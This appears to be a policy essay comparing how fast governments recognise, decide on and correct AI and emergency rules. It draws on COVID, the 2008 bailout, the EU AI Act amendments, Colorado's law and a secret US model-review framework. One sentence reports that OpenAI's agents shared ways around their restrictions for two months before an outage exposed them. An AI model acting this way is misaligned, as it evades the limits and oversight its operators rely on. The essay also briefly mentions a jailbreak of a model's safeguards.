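The lags differ widely from one episode to the next, even within one administration.

| Episode | Recognition lag | Decision lag | Implementation lag | Correction lag | Power used |
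|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Almost none | One to two months to the US order | Two more months for the framework | No known change | Executive order, voluntary for companies |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | At most 3 days, together with the decision | Included in the 3 days | Almost none | 18 days | Export-control law |
| Hugging Face | 10 days | No public US order; 34 more days to the EU's first requests for information | None to measure | None to measure | AI Act, for information only |
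| Accord and hotline | The same 10 days | Six to ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure | Unknown | Unknown | Persuasion and diplomacy |
| Cryptography | Short, by the labs' account; they withhold the dates | Two to six months to the public warning | To mid-2027 for two labs, 2030–2035 for agencies | 3 days to clear up the confusion | Requests and security guidance |

The Commerce Department made the quickest binding decision. It could act within three days because existing law already gave it the power, as was true of the Federal Reserve in 2008. The EU had a law written for AI, but legislators had delayed its enforcement and exempted the stage at which the July attack began.

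Governments recognized these risks quickly mostly because companies disclosed them. Anthropic warned governments about Mythos, Amazon apparently reported the jailbreak, Hugging Face and OpenAI revealed the break-in, and the labs told the NSA about the weaknesses in encryption. None of these warnings is known to have started with a government. The NSA may be able to start such warnings itself, since VandeHei describes it as the only federal agency with the skills to test the top models. He also reports that it examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew and sometimes delays them. Outsiders can't time decisions they can't see, so the table may make the American government look slower than it was.

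Central control had a less consistent effect. In June, officials who needed no one else's agreement took three days to act on a report that someone had bypassed a model's safeguards. In July, the same administration learned of an actual attack but issued no public order. Export controls might have covered OpenAI's unreleased model, since the June ban had applied to Anthropic's own employees. Officials may have thought OpenAI's voluntary pause was enough. Transformer raises the possibility that the administration treated Anthropic more harshly because it disliked the company.

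China is missing from this comparison. None of these dangers came from a Chinese company's model, so the year's events don't show how quickly Beijing would restrict one of its own developers in an emergency.

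## How well fast and slow governments correct their mistakes

On June 30, 2026, the US government lifted its export ban on two Anthropic models after 18 days. China kept its zero-COVID policy for about nine months after a committee of its own experts advised it to prepare for reopening. The national leadership could decide alone in both cases, so that power doesn't guarantee that a government will correct its mistakes quickly. A government that reacts quickly to old information can also make its mistakes worse.

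### Reacting to old information

Suppose the minister in Arden, the invented country where ministers can change rules by decree, controls how strict an AI rule is. The error is the number of points by which the rule is too lax, so a negative error means that it is too strict. In each period, the minister changes the rule by *k* times the error of *d* periods ago:

next error = current error − *k* × (error *d* periods ago)

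With *k* = 1, the minister corrects exactly the error in the latest report. With *k* = 1.2, the minister overcorrects by a fifth, as might happen if the public were angry. The table starts with a rule that has just become 10 points too lax.

| Period | *k* = 1.2, current information (*d* = 0) | *k* = 1.2, information one period old (*d* = 1) | *k* = 0.5, information one period old (*d* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
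| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −2 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −2 | 5 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −14 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −11.6 | −2.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5.2 | −2.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 19.1 | −1.25 |

The overcorrection hardly matters when the minister has current information. When the information is one period old, the minister does nothing at first, because the latest report still shows no problem. The minister then tightens the rule by 12 points, and does so again a period later because the new report describes the rule as it was before the first change. By period 6, the rule is 19 points too lax, whereas it would have stayed 10 points too lax if the minister had done nothing.

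The error shrinks to zero only if *k* is below 2 when *d* = 0, below 1 when *d* = 1 and below about 0.62 when *d* = 2. The general limit is 2cos(*d*π/(2*d* + 1)), which Matsunaga (1999) credits to Levin and May and to Kuruklis. Officials with old information should therefore make small corrections, as in the last column.

In this model, cutting a month from recognition helps as much as cutting a month from decision. But governments often try to speed up by deciding more often, which can backfire. Suppose reports are always two months old and *k* is 0.8. If the minister revises the rule every two months, the information is one period old and the error shrinks over time. If the minister revises it monthly, the same reports are two periods old and the error grows. Monthly revision would be safe with fresher reports.

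Noticing a problem can also take up most of the delay in correcting it. Casella (2020), in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled on the basis of daily test reports?*, estimated that infections took 9 to 12 days to show up in official figures in China, Italy, France and Britain. Casella assumed that deciding and acting took two to four days, so a government that decided instantly would still have faced most of the delay.

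Casella also calculated that officials can reliably hold an outbreak steady by adjusting restrictions only if the total delay is less than about a quarter of the doubling time. Infections were doubling every four to six days even after people had become more careful, so officials would have had about one day. Britain was trying to control its epidemic this way until March 16, 2020. A strong measure that stays in place can still work, because nobody is adjusting it based on old reports, but its effects show up late. In Italy, the number of active cases rose eightfold after the lockdown decision.

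Short delays may do little damage. *A feedback SIR (fSIR) model highlights advantages and limitations of infection-dependent mitigation* (2020) found in simulations that acting on information seven days old raised the peak of an epidemic by less than 10%, while acting on information 14 days old raised it by 25% and undid much of the benefit of responding to infections.

Under Casella's rule, AI regulators would have about 27 days to notice a change, decide and act at a four-month doubling time. OpenAI's agents shared ways around their restrictions for about two months before an outage exposed them, so noticing a problem could by itself take twice as long as the rule allows. The 27-day figure is only a rough guide, since nobody has shown that danger from AI grows as steadily as an epidemic.

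### China's exit from zero-COVID

China's early COVID-19 controls kept infections and deaths relatively low, and its leaders took this as proof that their political system worked. In January 2021, President Xi Jinping said that the pandemic made it clear which systems had done better, according to China Leadership Monitor. The Omicron variant, which arrived in late 2021, spread much faster and was less deadly, so the controls became more burdensome and less effective.

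The government's advisers saw this quickly. In March 2022, a committee of public health experts sent China's cabinet a report of more than 100 pages, according to an Associated Press investigation published by Medical Xpress (2023). The committee said that China should begin preparing for a possible reopening, and included detailed plans to boost a stalling vaccination campaign.

The need for change stayed hidden because people were afraid to talk about it. Chinese media blacklisted some experts. According to Taipei Times (2023), cabinet officials leaked a letter that April in which European businesses urged looser controls, because the officials wanted a debate but didn't feel able to start one. A Communist Party congress was due in October, and a medical expert quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Ignoring experts, China's sudden zero-COVID exit cost lives* (2023) said that "everybody waits for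 the party congress".

China ended its zero-Covid policy abruptly in early December. Pei (2023), in *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid*, attributes this to the policy's economic cost, growing evidence that it no longer worked, and the end of the congress. Senior officials in the main economic regions had also been reporting dire conditions, according to Zheng, in *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing's abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid*. Pei argues that preparation for reopening was poor because the leadership wanted a successful congress. In the model's terms, the government waited a long time and then made one very large correction.

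Central power alone doesn't explain China's delay. Singapore is also highly centralized and has had the same governing party since independence, yet it gave up strict controls much sooner. The South China Morning Post suggests that pride in China's early success gave its leaders the confidence to keep the policy after Singapore and Australia had dropped theirs. Because China's leaders had presented the policy as evidence that their whole system worked, an official who questioned it was also questioning them.

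The historian Tooze, in *Whither China?*, dates the crisis in China's zero-Covid policy to Omicron in 2022 and calls it a myth that the policy meant three years of lockdown, as critics often say. If he is right, the mistake lasted about a year, and the policy may not have been a mistake for the first two years.

### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The EU learned from missed deadlines, which were hard to hide, that the technical standards for the AI Act's high-risk duties weren't ready. *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), by Tristan Marcelin of the European Parliament's research service, gives the dates of those deadlines. Most of the later dates come from the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

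| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks Europe's standards bodies for standards by April 2025 |
| April 2025 | The standards bodies miss the deadline |
| August 2025 | They miss an extended deadline |
| November 19, 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus |
| May 7, 2026 | Parliament and the member governments reach a provisional deal |
| June 16, 2026 | Parliament approves it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions |
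| June 29, 2026 | The member governments adopt it |
| July 27, 2026 | It enters into force, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun |

The EU needed just over eight months to amend a law that had taken 38 months to pass. Legislators had to finish by a fixed date, and a large majority wanted to postpone duties that companies couldn't yet meet. But 15 months passed between the first missed deadline and the correction, seven of them before the Commission proposed a change.

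The Commission first wanted the duties to begin once the standards were ready, and by December 2, 2027, at the latest for most high-risk systems, according to the industry group Leaseurope. Legislators instead set fixed dates of December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for AI built into products (EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*). Fixed dates help companies plan, but the standards bodies had finished only one standard by October 2026, so the EU may have to postpone the duties again.

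The Omnibus also made the Act stricter in one respect. After a scandal involving xAI's chatbot Grok, legislators banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, starting December 2, 2026. Because the law was already open for amendment, they could add the ban without starting a separate bill.

People disagree about whether the postponement corrected a mistake. Raposo thinks the mistake was to demand too much of high-risk systems, and the new dates don't change those demands. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, took the opposite view in Euronews (2025), warning that people could be refused loans because of a biased model without knowing it. The postponement delays any benefit from the duties by 16 months, and nobody will learn from experience whether they are sound until 2028.

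### One signature to make, one to repeal

American AI policy changed twice in less than three years. President Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 that required companies to report their largest models. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. In June 2026, Trump signed his own order inviting companies to submit unreleased models for testing.

A president can change an executive order almost immediately, whether or not the order is working. An election prompted the 2025 repeal of President Biden's AI order, and no review had found that the order had failed. Easy repeal helps correct mistakes, but it also puts policies that work at risk and gives companies less reason to spend money complying with a rule that may not outlast the president.

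The executive can also act on outdated information. In July 2026, the Trump administration singled out a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms in a proposal against state AI laws, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). Colorado had repealed that law two months earlier.

### Colorado rewrites its law before it starts

Colorado's law, signed in May 2024, was the first in the United States to put broad duties on companies that make or use high-risk AI, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. They instead postponed it from February to June 30, 2026.

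That April, xAI challenged the law in court with the Justice Department's support, and on April 27 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). After two years without fixing the law, the legislature replaced it in 13 days. Senators introduced the replacement on May 1, the two chambers passed it by 34 votes to 1 and 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

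Colorado's SB 189 drops the state AI law's duty to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, its compulsory risk programs and its yearly impact assessments, according to *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026). It requires companies to tell people when software materially influences a decision the law covers. People who are turned down may correct wrong data and ask for a human review. EPIC, a privacy group, objects that the law exempts many of the companies most likely to use such software and doesn't let individuals sue.

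Even the new start date, January 1, 2027, faces opposition. The attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asks for at least 12 months after the state publishes its final rules.

Changing a law before it takes effect causes little disruption, because companies haven't yet reorganized around it. But since Colorado's 2024 law never took effect, nobody knows how much discrimination it would have prevented or what it would have cost. Legislators changed it based on predictions of its effects, under pressure from a lawsuit and the president.

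### Do temporary laws end?

The new Colorado law gives companies 60 days to fix most violations before the state can sue, and that grace period expires in 2030. Colorado's experience with such sunset clauses dates to 1976, when it became the first state to pass a general sunset law, which closed state agencies on set dates unless legislators renewed them. Dozens of states copied it within about five years. By 1990, around a dozen had repealed or suspended their versions, partly because reviewing agencies took a lot of work and closed few important ones.

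Governments often extend emergency laws past their original expiry dates. In November 1974, the British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act eight days after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham pubs. Parliament kept renewing or replacing it until 2000, when it passed a permanent law. In the United States, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed one about Iran every year since 1979. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs similarly found that American government grew in each crisis and shrank only partly afterwards.

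Sunset clauses work better when a legislature must vote to renew a power and the public knows how officials have used it. The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, contained 16 surveillance powers that would expire at the end of 2005. Congress later made 14 of them permanent. It repeatedly extended another, which the NSA was secretly using to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. After newspapers revealed the program in 2013, Congress ended the bulk collection when the power next came up for renewal, in 2015.

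Temporary powers sometimes end on schedule. Most of those in Britain's Coronavirus Act lapsed after two years, in March 2022. By then, few people still defended them. For AI, this suggests that an emergency power to shut down models should expire unless legislators vote to keep it, and that officials should have to publicly report each use.

### States as experiments

In 1932, Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a single state could "serve as a laboratory" and try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. Federalism should therefore help a country correct its mistakes, if states copy what works.

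Governments sometimes copy policies that have worked elsewhere. Craig Volden (2006), in *States as Policy Laboratories*, found that when states changed their health insurance programs for children from low-income families, they were more likely to copy states that had succeeded in insuring more poor children. But success isn't always the main influence. Stefano DellaVigna and Woojin Kim (2022), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, followed more than 700 state policies since the 1950s. Until 2000, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a policy was whether nearby states had adopted it. Since then, the best predictor has been whether politically similar states have.

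It may be possible to reduce this bias. In experiments with American local officials, Daniel Butler, Volden and colleagues (2017, *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*) found that officials were less willing to learn about policies that didn't fit their ideology. This reluctance shrank when they heard that a policy had succeeded or that members of their party had adopted it. Publishing evidence that an AI rule worked could therefore help it spread across party lines.

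So far, states have had few results to copy. New York's governor signed the state's AI safety law in December 2025, before California's had taken effect, so New York couldn't have learned from California's experience. Illinois followed in July 2026, when California's law had been in force for six months. Democrats governed all three states.

Frontier AI laws are also hard to test by comparing states. Companies usually release the same model in every state, so a safety plan that California requires also protects people in Texas, and comparing the two states would show no difference. The worst accidents are rare, so a state could have a useless law for years without finding out. Legislators would learn much more from state experiments with laws on hiring software, because each state has thousands of hiring decisions to compare.

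### Which governments correct best

China's centralized government was the quickest, taking about nine months to act on its experts' report. The EU took 15 months after the first missed deadline, and Colorado took two years after its governor expressed reservations. But the European and Colorado rules hadn't started, so their faults mostly wasted companies' time and planning, while China was testing and quarantining millions of people. The harm done during the delay matters more than its length, so a mistaken policy already in force needs to be corrected much faster than one that hasn't started.

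A centralized government probably corrects mistakes fastest when people can safely give its leaders bad news. It can change course with a single decision, so a free press, independent data and an opposition that wants to replace it help it more than they help a government that is slow for other reasons. Without them, central power can prolong a mistake, as it did in China. A consensus-based government changes course more slowly, but each party or member state has its own reasons to point out problems. It corrects mistakes best when failures are visible and it faces a deadline, as in the EU.

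A federal system limits how many people a bad state rule reaches, and courts can act quickly. In Colorado, a judge blocked enforcement within weeks of the lawsuit. But courts mostly decide whether a rule is lawful, not whether it is out of date. Companies can also sue over a rule that is too strict much more easily than the public can sue over one that doesn't exist. Courts are therefore better at correcting overregulation than missing rules, which voters have to fix through elections. At a four-month doubling time, 12 doublings occur between presidential elections.

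No form of government has independent data on AI, so giving regulators more power to decide quickly would leave them close to the unstable case in Arden. Inspectors with access to companies' logs would help centralized, federal and consensus-based governments alike.

### When the harm can't be undone

Correcting a faulty rule limits future harm but can't undo harm already done. Suppose the rule leaves a 2% chance each month of an irreversible disaster, such as the theft of a dangerous model's weights. The total chance would be 2% if the government corrected the rule after one month, 17% with China's lag of nine months, 26% with the EU's 15 months, and 38% with Colorado's 24 months. Only a safeguard in force before the danger appears can keep the total near zero.

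Swings in policy are also more dangerous when one kind of error can't be undone. Suppose a disaster becomes certain once the rule is more than 15 points too lax. Arden's minister, overreacting to old reports, passes that limit in period 6, although doing nothing would have kept the rule 5 points short of it. A government facing such a risk should start strict and loosen the rule in small steps as better information arrives.

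That advice fits a short hold on releasing a model, because a company can release the model later but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. It fits less well where strictness also does permanent harm. For example, approving an AI-designed drug doesn't help patients who died during the review. In such cases, as in the option-value model, a government has to weigh the irreversible losses from being too strict against those from being too lenient, even if it can change its decisions quickly.

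## Whether fast decisions keep public consent

A government that restricts an AI model before the danger is certain asks people to accept a decision that few of them helped make. They are more likely to accept it if they think the government had the right to make it. Political scientists call this legitimacy. A rule without legitimacy may fail immediately because people ignore it, or later because the next government repeals it.

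### Three sources of legitimacy

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two reasons for accepting a decision. Input legitimacy comes from people taking part, mostly through elections and representatives. Output legitimacy comes from a policy solving the problem it was meant to solve. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how officials reach a decision, such as whether they work competently, explain themselves and listen to those affected.

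Suppose Arden's minister bans an AI product overnight by decree. Nobody outside the ministry took part or saw the evidence, so only the result can win people over. If fraud then falls by half, many will probably accept the ban, but if it doesn't, they have no other reason to. If Brell's parliament debates a rule for eight months and the rule fails, it can keep public support more easily because the losing side had its say. But if thousands of people lose their savings during those eight months, the careful procedure may not impress them.

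Good results and public participation can therefore each make up for a lack of the other. According to Schmidt, a fair and open process can't make up for a policy that fails or that nobody voted for, but a secretive or corrupt process can discredit an otherwise sound policy.

Scharpf points out that the amount of legitimacy a government needs depends on what it asks of people. When a decision threatens their vital interests or deep convictions, the government needs much stronger arguments to persuade them to comply. In 2012, Germany's parliament approved the euro area's permanent rescue fund by a two-thirds majority, yet about 37,000 Germans joined a legal challenge to it. In *Ideational power and pathways*, Carstensen describes how the two sides in the euro crisis fought over all three kinds of legitimacy.

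### Does trust change results?

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of trust in the pandemic, covering 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. The researchers adjusted each country's infection rate for things governments can't easily change, such as altitude, income and the season. They then tested 28 other factors, one at a time, to see which were associated with fewer infections.

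Trust in government and trust in other people predicted lower infection rates, but official scores for pandemic preparedness and a country's level of electoral democracy didn't predict them. If trust in government had been at least as high in every country as in Denmark, the world would have had about 13% fewer infections (range 6% to 18%), assuming the link is causal. The same calculation for trust in other people gives about 40% fewer (range 24% to 51%).

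Trust in government is closer to consent, so the smaller figure matters more here. Even that figure may be too high. Bollyky and colleagues say their study wasn't designed to find causes. Countries where people distrust each other also tend to have more inequality and corruption, and testing factors one at a time can't separate their effects. Some of the surveys date from 2020 or 2021, so a government that handled the virus well may have earned trust by doing so. People in authoritarian countries may also hesitate to tell an interviewer that they distrust the government.

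*Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* found lower death rates where people trusted each other more. It used surveys from 2002 to 2018, so the pandemic couldn't have affected the answers. *Government Reactions, Citizens' Responses, and COVID-19 around the World* (Reiersen, Romero-Hernández and Adán-González, 2022) compared 98 countries and found fewer deaths where people trusted their government, but more where elections were freer and fairer. It relied on confirmed deaths, which some autocracies undercounted. Bollyky and colleagues adjusted for underreporting and found no link between democracy and higher deaths.

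In *Trust and compliance to public health policies in times of COVID-19* (2020), the economists Olivier Bargain and Ulugbek Aminjonov tested whether people obeyed lockdowns by comparing how much residents of different European regions moved around before and after the announcements. People in regions with high trust in politicians cut unnecessary trips by more, and trust made a bigger difference as the rules got stricter. Lasting differences in how much people moved around can't explain a change that began with the lockdown, but high-trust regions may have had more jobs that people could do from home, which would also have reduced trips.

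During the Ebola epidemic in Liberia, people who distrusted the government took fewer precautions and were less likely to obey its distancing rules, according to surveys reported in *Public health and public trust* (Robert Blair, Benjamin Morse and Lily Tsai, 2017). They understood the disease as well as everyone else did, so better information alone wouldn't have eliminated the difference.

A simple model shows how much compliance could matter. Suppose each infected person infects 2.5 others, and a lockdown prevents 75% of those infections among people who obey it. If a share *c* of people obey, each infected person infects 2.5 × (1 − 0.75*c*) others, so the epidemic shrinks only if more than 80% obey.

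| | Locks down today, 70% obey | Locks down a week later, 90% obey |
|---|---|---|
| New infections when the lockdown starts | 1,000 | About 5,000 |
| Others infected by each person during the lockdown | 1.19 | 0.81 |
| Direction of the epidemic | Grows slowly | Shrinks |

About three weeks after the earlier lockdown, the government that waited has fewer new infections each day, though more of its people have caught the virus in total. The example assumes a week of persuasion would raise compliance by 20 percentage points, and I know of no evidence that it would.

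Quick action may even raise trust. *The effect of COVID-19 lockdowns on political support* (Damien Bol and colleagues, 2021) compared Western Europeans who answered a survey just before their country locked down with those who answered just after. Trust in government and satisfaction with democracy were higher after the lockdown began. The survey ended in April 2020, before people had spent many months under restrictions, so it offers little evidence of how long the boost lasted.

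AI rules depend less on this kind of compliance because a handful of companies build frontier models, so millions of people don't have to change their behavior. A rule about what people may do with models they have already downloaded would be an exception. Otherwise, lack of consent would weaken an AI rule mainly through lawsuits and elections. President Biden's order on AI lasted less than 15 months before his successor revoked it.

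### Who should lead in an emergency?

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule make the best-known argument for letting the executive lead. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that legislatures and courts lack the speed and information to manage a crisis, so they usually end up giving the executive most of what it wants. They don't think this leads to dictatorship, because presidents still need votes and need people to believe them, and so have reasons to accept limits that no court could impose. For example, a president may appoint members of the other party or let an independent commission investigate.

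In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), the political theorist William Scheuerman argues that a legislature needs time to hear different interests, while people expect an executive to act at once. As economic and social life speeds up, more questions seem to need an immediate answer, so power drifts from legislatures to executives even if nobody decides that it should. This gradual shift worries him more than any single emergency.

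The disagreement is largely about whether politics can take back power granted in an emergency. This is easier when the emergency has an obvious end, as a bank run does. AI progress has no such end, so a president could describe each new model as a reason to keep emergency powers. Scheuerman's argument therefore fits AI better than it fits most of the crises that Posner and Vermeule discuss.

V-Dem, a Swedish institute that measures democracy, examined how 144 countries used emergency powers against COVID, looking for abuses such as measures without a time limit and restrictions on the press or legislature. Its report *Autocratization Turns Viral* (2021) found that most democracies behaved responsibly, but that nine had major violations and 23 had moderate ones. This gives Posner and Vermeule some support, since political restraint held in most places where voters could remove their leaders.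 In *Pandemic backsliding* (2021), Amanda Edgell and colleagues found no sign that governments with more violations had lower death rates, so the abuses can't be excused as necessary to save lives.

In *More Power to Government = More People Killed?*, the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt (2018) compared deaths from natural disasters across countries whose constitutions give the executive different amounts of extra power in an emergency. After allowing for the severity of each disaster, they found that more people died where the constitution gave the executive more power. They had not expected this, and they suspect that some governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power. The emergency powers may not cause the deaths, since countries with a history of authoritarian rule may have both generous emergency powers and poor rescue services. Still, the result is some evidence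 against the view that more executive power reliably produces better results.

Courts can check emergency powers, but usually too late to matter at the time. Spain's government declared a state of emergency in March 2020, during which parliament's work was limited. The Constitutional Court ruled 16 months later that the strict home lockdown, which had ended more than a year earlier, had been unconstitutional because the government had declared the wrong kind of emergency.

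### A rescue that worked and that voters hated

The American bank rescue of 2008 lost public support even though it had both participation and results. Congress voted for it, and the Treasury eventually got back more than it had put into the banks. The Congressional Budget Office puts the cost of the whole program at about $31 billion, out of the $700 billion that Congress approved. But in a 2010 Gallup poll, about six in ten Americans disapproved of the aid to banks. That May, Utah Republicans refused to renominate Senator Bob Bennett, who had voted for the rescue, while some in the hall chanted "TARP", the program's initials.

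People mostly objected to who benefited from the 2008 financial bailouts. In March 2009, after taxpayers had rescued AIG, the company paid about $165 million in bonuses to staff in the division whose bets had nearly destroyed it. Output legitimacy, or public acceptance based on results, depends on what people count as a good result, and they can't easily see that a worse crash was avoided. A government that prevented an AI disaster would have the same difficulty, because voters would see only the downsides of its restrictions.

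The two weeks Congress took did improve the procedure. The Treasury's first proposal was about three pages long and would have stopped courts and agencies from reviewing its decisions. Congress dropped that clause and added an oversight panel and a special inspector general. This is a good argument for a short delay, since the added time brought real accountability and did only modest harm.

Posner and Vermeule's political check also depends on voters knowing whom to blame. In a 2010 poll by the Pew Research Center, 47% of Americans thought the rescue had begun under President Obama, and only 34% knew that it had begun under President Bush. Voters often punished politicians who were not responsible for the rescue.

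### Licensing without a law

By August 2026, after acting against two AI companies' models that summer, the White House had a framework for reviewing models before release, but Congress hadn't voted on it. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, the legal scholar Heath (2026) criticized the June order behind the framework for relying on broad executive discretion and trying to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

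Critics on the right and left see the arrangement as compulsory. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls it voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, describes it as an involuntary system of licensing. The label matters because companies can challenge an ordinary rule in court, but a company that has "volunteered" has no rule to challenge. It may also not want to annoy officials who could delay its next model.

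The table compares the framework with three other fast decisions.

| Decision | Who had granted the power | What outsiders could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank rescue, 2008 | Congress, in a new law | An oversight panel and an inspector general reported publicly | Banks survived; most people disapproved |
| European Central Bank's bond pledge, 2012 | Member states, by treaty, though Germans disputed this in court | The bank published its main terms | Borrowing costs fell |
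| Guarantee for Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, 2023 | Congress, in a 1991 law | Congress's auditors had to review it | Deposits stabilized |
| US review of unreleased AI models, 2026 | No new law; the government withholds its legal reasoning | The government withholds the text | Unknown |

Participation and accountability did not slow the decision on the 2023 guarantee, because participation came before the emergency and accountability came after it. The AI framework does not yet have either.

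#### The secret framework

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes the concentration of executive power, requested the AI testing framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to see many government records. It sued on September 1. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government then declined to release key documents despite an agreement with the group that month.

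Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that on October 30, officials said all 30 records they had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from release. One record is the seven-page framework itself. Another is a draft executive order that the government cites as the record of its legal authority. The remaining 28 are messages telling AI labs which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. The government's reasons include national security, confidential business information and the privacy of legal advice.

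Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the hacking tests would make them easier to game and show attackers which weaknesses worry the government. But officials could publish the rules without the tests, so that companies and the public know which models the framework covers, how long a review may take and how to appeal. Conner (2026), writing in Lawfare, notes that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

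Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests, the usual remedy, are also slow. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and that a simple request to the Department of Education took 171 days on average. At a four-month doubling time, AI systems would go through about 1.4 doublings in that time. The records a reporter received would describe a process that officials had applied to older models.

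#### Fears of favoritism

A government that can delay a product can ask for something in return. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, worries that officials who start by asking about safety could later use their leverage to restrict speech. Writing for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the administration has already made companies compete with one another for favorable treatment and has retaliated against AI companies that limited the use of their technology.

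The 2026 record doesn't show whether the reviews have been fair. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the limits on OpenAI's next model as a sign that officials hadn't singled out Anthropic, but outsiders can't compare the reasons for the two decisions. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

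The unpublished list of trusted partners raises a similar question. A company with early access to a powerful model can fix its software or develop new products before its competitors. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists, which suggests the labs proposed them. Without the list, the public can't tell whether officials turned any customers down, or why. Secrecy also hurts officials who acted fairly, because they can't prove it.

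Posner and Vermeule's argument is weakest here. They expect public opinion to restrain the executive when law doesn't, but voters can't judge a policy whose contents they don't know. A president who wanted to keep making fast decisions and gain voters' trust could publish the framework and let an independent body review each decision, which is the kind of voluntary limit Posner and Vermeule predict. By early November, the administration had done neither.

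### Slow government loses consent too

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held this view in February, while 2% said AI was advancing too slowly. In May, 71% gave a similar answer to YouGov (2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports 64% in an AP-NORC poll, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The questions differed, so the small changes between polls aren't evidence of a trend.

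People who think AI is developing too fast may want a slower industry and a careful legislature rather than faster government. Other answers in the same AP-NORC poll are better evidence that people expect the government to do something. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten adults think it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and that 67% disapprove of how President Trump is handling AI. A science teacher in Utah complained to them that the government was letting companies "do whatever they want".

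Some people may disapprove because they worry mostly about jobs or data centers, rather than because of inaction. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said neither party could be trusted to handle AI well, more than chose either one. A fast decision by either party would therefore start with little goodwill.

Doing nothing also leaves important decisions to unelected people. When Anthropic decided in April who could use Claude Mythos Preview, the choice may have been good, but the public had no part in it. Slow lawmaking protects input legitimacy only if the matter can wait for the legislature, because otherwise a company or a president decides first.

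Voters don't agree on who should oversee AI. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% chose state governments and 24% chose Congress. Only 11% chose the president, who then took the fastest binding action of 2026. The poll came before the 2026 incidents, which may have changed some minds, but it suggests that few voters initially wanted the president to make these decisions. Eight in ten voters in the same poll preferred a careful approach to AI over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

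A government can sometimes consult people quickly. In March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers to recruit people for a discussion of online fraud, including deepfake advertisements. About 450 people, selected to resemble the population, met online in small groups for a day. They broadly supported making platforms verify advertisers, and parliament passed a law with that requirement in July. Almost everybody wants fraud stopped, so the participants had less to argue about than they would over blocking a new AI model. They could also rely on their own experience of scam ads, whereas a panel on frontier AI would need evidence that companies and governments now keep private.
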